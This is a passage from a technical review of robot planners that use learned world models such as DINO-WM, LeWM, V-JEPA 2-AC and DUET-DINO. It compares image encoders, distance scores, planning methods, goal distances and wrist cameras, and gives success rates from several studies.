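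The extra spatial detail in patches could improve the score, the predictions or both. The predictions did improve on Push-T, as measured by LPIPS, which scores how different two images look. Images reconstructed from predicted patches had an error of 0.007, compared with 0.039 for the single DINO vector. When the pusher had to move objects of unfamiliar shapes, success with patches was only 34%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting how the new shapes would move.

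Terver and colleagues compared DINO and V-JEPA encoders of the same size, each with 256 patches per image. DINO did clearly better, and DINOv3 beat DINOv2 only in the more realistic scenes. They suggest that DINO separates objects more sharply, so a moving object changes only a few patches and is easier to predict. In Liu and Ding's placement tests, the two kinds of encoder did about equally well when the simulator supplied the futures, which is consistent with this explanation.

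Terver and colleagues found that squared differences generally worked better than absolute differences, but the advantage varied widely between tasks. With squared differences, their best model's score rose from 46.7% to 78.8% in a two-room task, but by less than eight points in every other task. The gain may have been larger in the two-room task because only a dot moves in its images, and squaring gives more weight to the few patches that change most. On real robot videos, DINO-WM scored slightly higher with absolute differences (41.7) than with squared ones (39.4).

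Terver and colleagues computed those video scores by comparing the planner's commands with the recorded ones in 16 videos of a real arm. No robot executed the plans, so the scores are not success rates.

### Smooth distances and imagined grasps

Gradient descent is a rough test of the distance's shape. It starts from one plan and repeatedly changes it to lower the predicted distance, so it tends to get stuck in local minima. Terver and colleagues compared gradient descent with CEM, and the table gives success in percent.

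| Task | Best model, CEM | DINO-WM, CEM | DINO-WM, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 83.9 | 81.6 | 14.5 |
| Two rooms | 78.8 | 64.1 | 0.1 |
| Push-T | 70.2 | 66.0 | 8.1 |
| Meta-World, reach | 58.2 | 44.8 | 62.2 |
| Meta-World, reach-wall | 41.6 | 35.1 | 50.0 |
| RoboCasa, reach | 25.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 |
| RoboCasa, place | 30.7 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

DINO-WM's 66% on Push-T is below the 90% that Zhou and colleagues report. One likely reason is that Terver and colleagues executed a single 30-step plan on this task, while Zhou and colleagues let the robot replan.

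Gradient descent beat CEM on both Meta-World reaching tasks, which suggests that the distance decreases fairly smoothly towards the goal when only the arm has to move. In the two rooms, gradient descent almost always failed because the agent ran into the wall or got stuck at the edge of the image. RoboCasa's reaching task doesn't fit the Meta-World pattern. Its models had trained on real robot videos, and the best one predicted the arm too far to the left in every reaching episode, so prediction errors may have kept gradient descent from following a usable slope in the distance.

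Even for reaching, the distance becomes less useful close to the goal. Without readings of its own joints, the Meta-World arm often got near the target and then oscillated around it. Terver and colleagues explain that small movements there hardly change the embedding. Adding the robot's own position to both the model and the score improved results. High success at reaching therefore depends partly on counting an attempt as successful if the arm ends within several centimetres of the target.

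The robot failed in a different way on tasks with objects. In a Meta-World task where it has to move an object between bins, the model predicted that the gripper had picked up the object, but in the simulator the arm moved to the target without it. The score may still have ranked the predicted outcome correctly.

### Goals within reach of one plan

Sakib and colleagues note that researchers typically test these planners on goals about 25 steps away. Zhou and colleagues chose Push-T goals that the robot could reach within 25 steps, and Terver and colleagues used 30, because their planners did not do well on more distant goals. The Push-T recordings last 100 to 300 steps, so 25 steps are a twelfth to a quarter of a recording.

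For LeWM, 25 steps is also the length of one plan, so the planner can compare plans that finish the task and rarely has to score a half-finished one. LeWM's success on PointMaze-Medium had already fallen to 50% at 50 steps. *LeWorldModel* reports results competitive with planners that use large pretrained encoders, although LeWM has only 15 million parameters and learns from the task's own images. Success at short range therefore doesn't depend on a pretrained encoder.

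The number of steps is only a rough measure of the distance to a goal, because the robot in a recording may wander, so Sakib and colleagues also counted hops through their graph. Across 20 combinations of task and distance, LeWM's success had a rank correlation of −0.90 with the number of hops. The table shows the most distant goals in five tasks.

| Task | Steps to goal | Typical hops to goal | LeWM success (%) |
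|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, an arm with no object | 150 | 10 | 60 |
| Two-Room | 75 | 11 | 31 |
| Moving a cube | 150 | 13 | 19 |
| Push-T | 150 | 18 | 5 |
| PointMaze-Medium | 200 | 34 | 13 |

Push-T goals were about half as many hops away as those in PointMaze-Medium, but LeWM solved fewer of them, so goal distance isn't the whole explanation. This result fits LeWM's tendency to put the pusher in place without moving the block to its goal. Favoring the pusher does less harm when the goal is near. In the version of Push-T that Terver and colleagues used, success requires both the pusher and the block to reach their places in the goal image, so the robot needs the correct pusher pose anyway.

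### Moving the arm, with or without an object

In tasks that only involve moving the arm, the planner can reach a goal in stages when it is too far away for one plan, because each move towards the final pose usually makes the image more similar to the goal image. Gradient descent solved 62% of the reaching episodes in Meta-World, where the goals lie well beyond a single plan. Sakib's planner solved 96% of reach-wall episodes with exact dynamics, which suggests that prediction errors cause many of the failures in the reaching results above.

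Carrying an object should be nearly as easy as reaching, as long as the object stays in the gripper. The results partly support this. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 75% of trials carrying the cup and 75% carrying the box. In RoboCasa, the planners that Terver and colleagues tested with CEM did slightly better at placing an object already in the gripper than at reaching for one. They did poorly at picking objects up, because a small error in the gripper's predicted position can make it miss a small object.

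A firm grip alone is not enough, though. V-JEPA 2-AC solved only one of Liu and Ding's 21 placement tasks, where the first candidate plans could not reach most of the goals. Terver and colleagues found RoboCasa's standard pick-and-place tasks too long for their planners, so they made easier ones in which the arm and object started closer to the target.

### A second camera on the wrist

In all these successes, the goal image came from the same camera position as the robot's later images, so we can't tell from these results how much success depends on a fixed camera. Terver and colleagues had to adjust the view in RoboCasa to resemble the training recordings before their models could predict well. That problem, like V-JEPA 2-AC's dependence on camera position, concerns the predictor, so we still don't know how sensitive the distance is to camera position.

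Nilavadi, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *DUET-DINO*, used a fixed side camera and a second camera mounted on the robot's wrist. Frozen DINOv3 encodes both images. Two predictors, one per camera, exchange information before each prediction. The planner then scores a plan by

$$J = \frac{\ell_{\text{side}} + \ell_{\text{wrist}}}{(\ell_{\text{side}} + \ell_{\text{wrist}})_0} ,$$

where each ℓ is the absolute difference between predicted and goal embeddings, and the denominator is the same sum for a robot that doesn't move. A score below 1 means that the plan should bring the robot closer to the goal images than waiting would. The denominator is the same for all candidates, so it doesn't change their order.

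With this score, the robot succeeded in 92% of reaching trials, 72.5% of trials that also required approaching at an angle, and 60% of trials that required grasping and lifting an object. The planner controlled the gripper's position, rotation and opening, whereas earlier work usually left out rotation. Nilavadi and colleagues report better results with both cameras than with either alone.

They also tested a planner with predictors trained separately for each camera. It used the same combined distance but did worse than DUET-DINO, so part of DUET-DINO's advantage comes from better predictions. The wrist view probably improves the score as well, especially for grasping. An object between the fingers fills much of the wrist image, so an empty gripper in the right pose should look very different from the goal. A test with exact dynamics could show whether the wrist view improves the score.

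The wrist camera moves with the hand, so a planner can succeed without a fixed camera. The distance seems to lead to the right outcome only if the camera's view matches the goal image when the robot reaches the right state.

### Pictures of the steps in between

DUET-DINO's lifting task and V-JEPA 2-AC's pick-and-place tasks used a series of goal images. These images serve as nearby targets, like the demonstration frames in Sakib's Meta-World test. A series is unnecessary if the goal is already near, and DINO-WM solved 90% of its Push-T tasks with a single goal image.

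But the two extra goal images make the method much less convenient for the user. A user can photograph a tidy kitchen without a robot, though to get a picture of the gripper holding a cup, someone usually has to steer the arm into that pose first. Assran and colleagues report no pick-and-place trials with only the final picture, so we don't know how much of their 80% success with the cup and 65% with the box depended on the other two.
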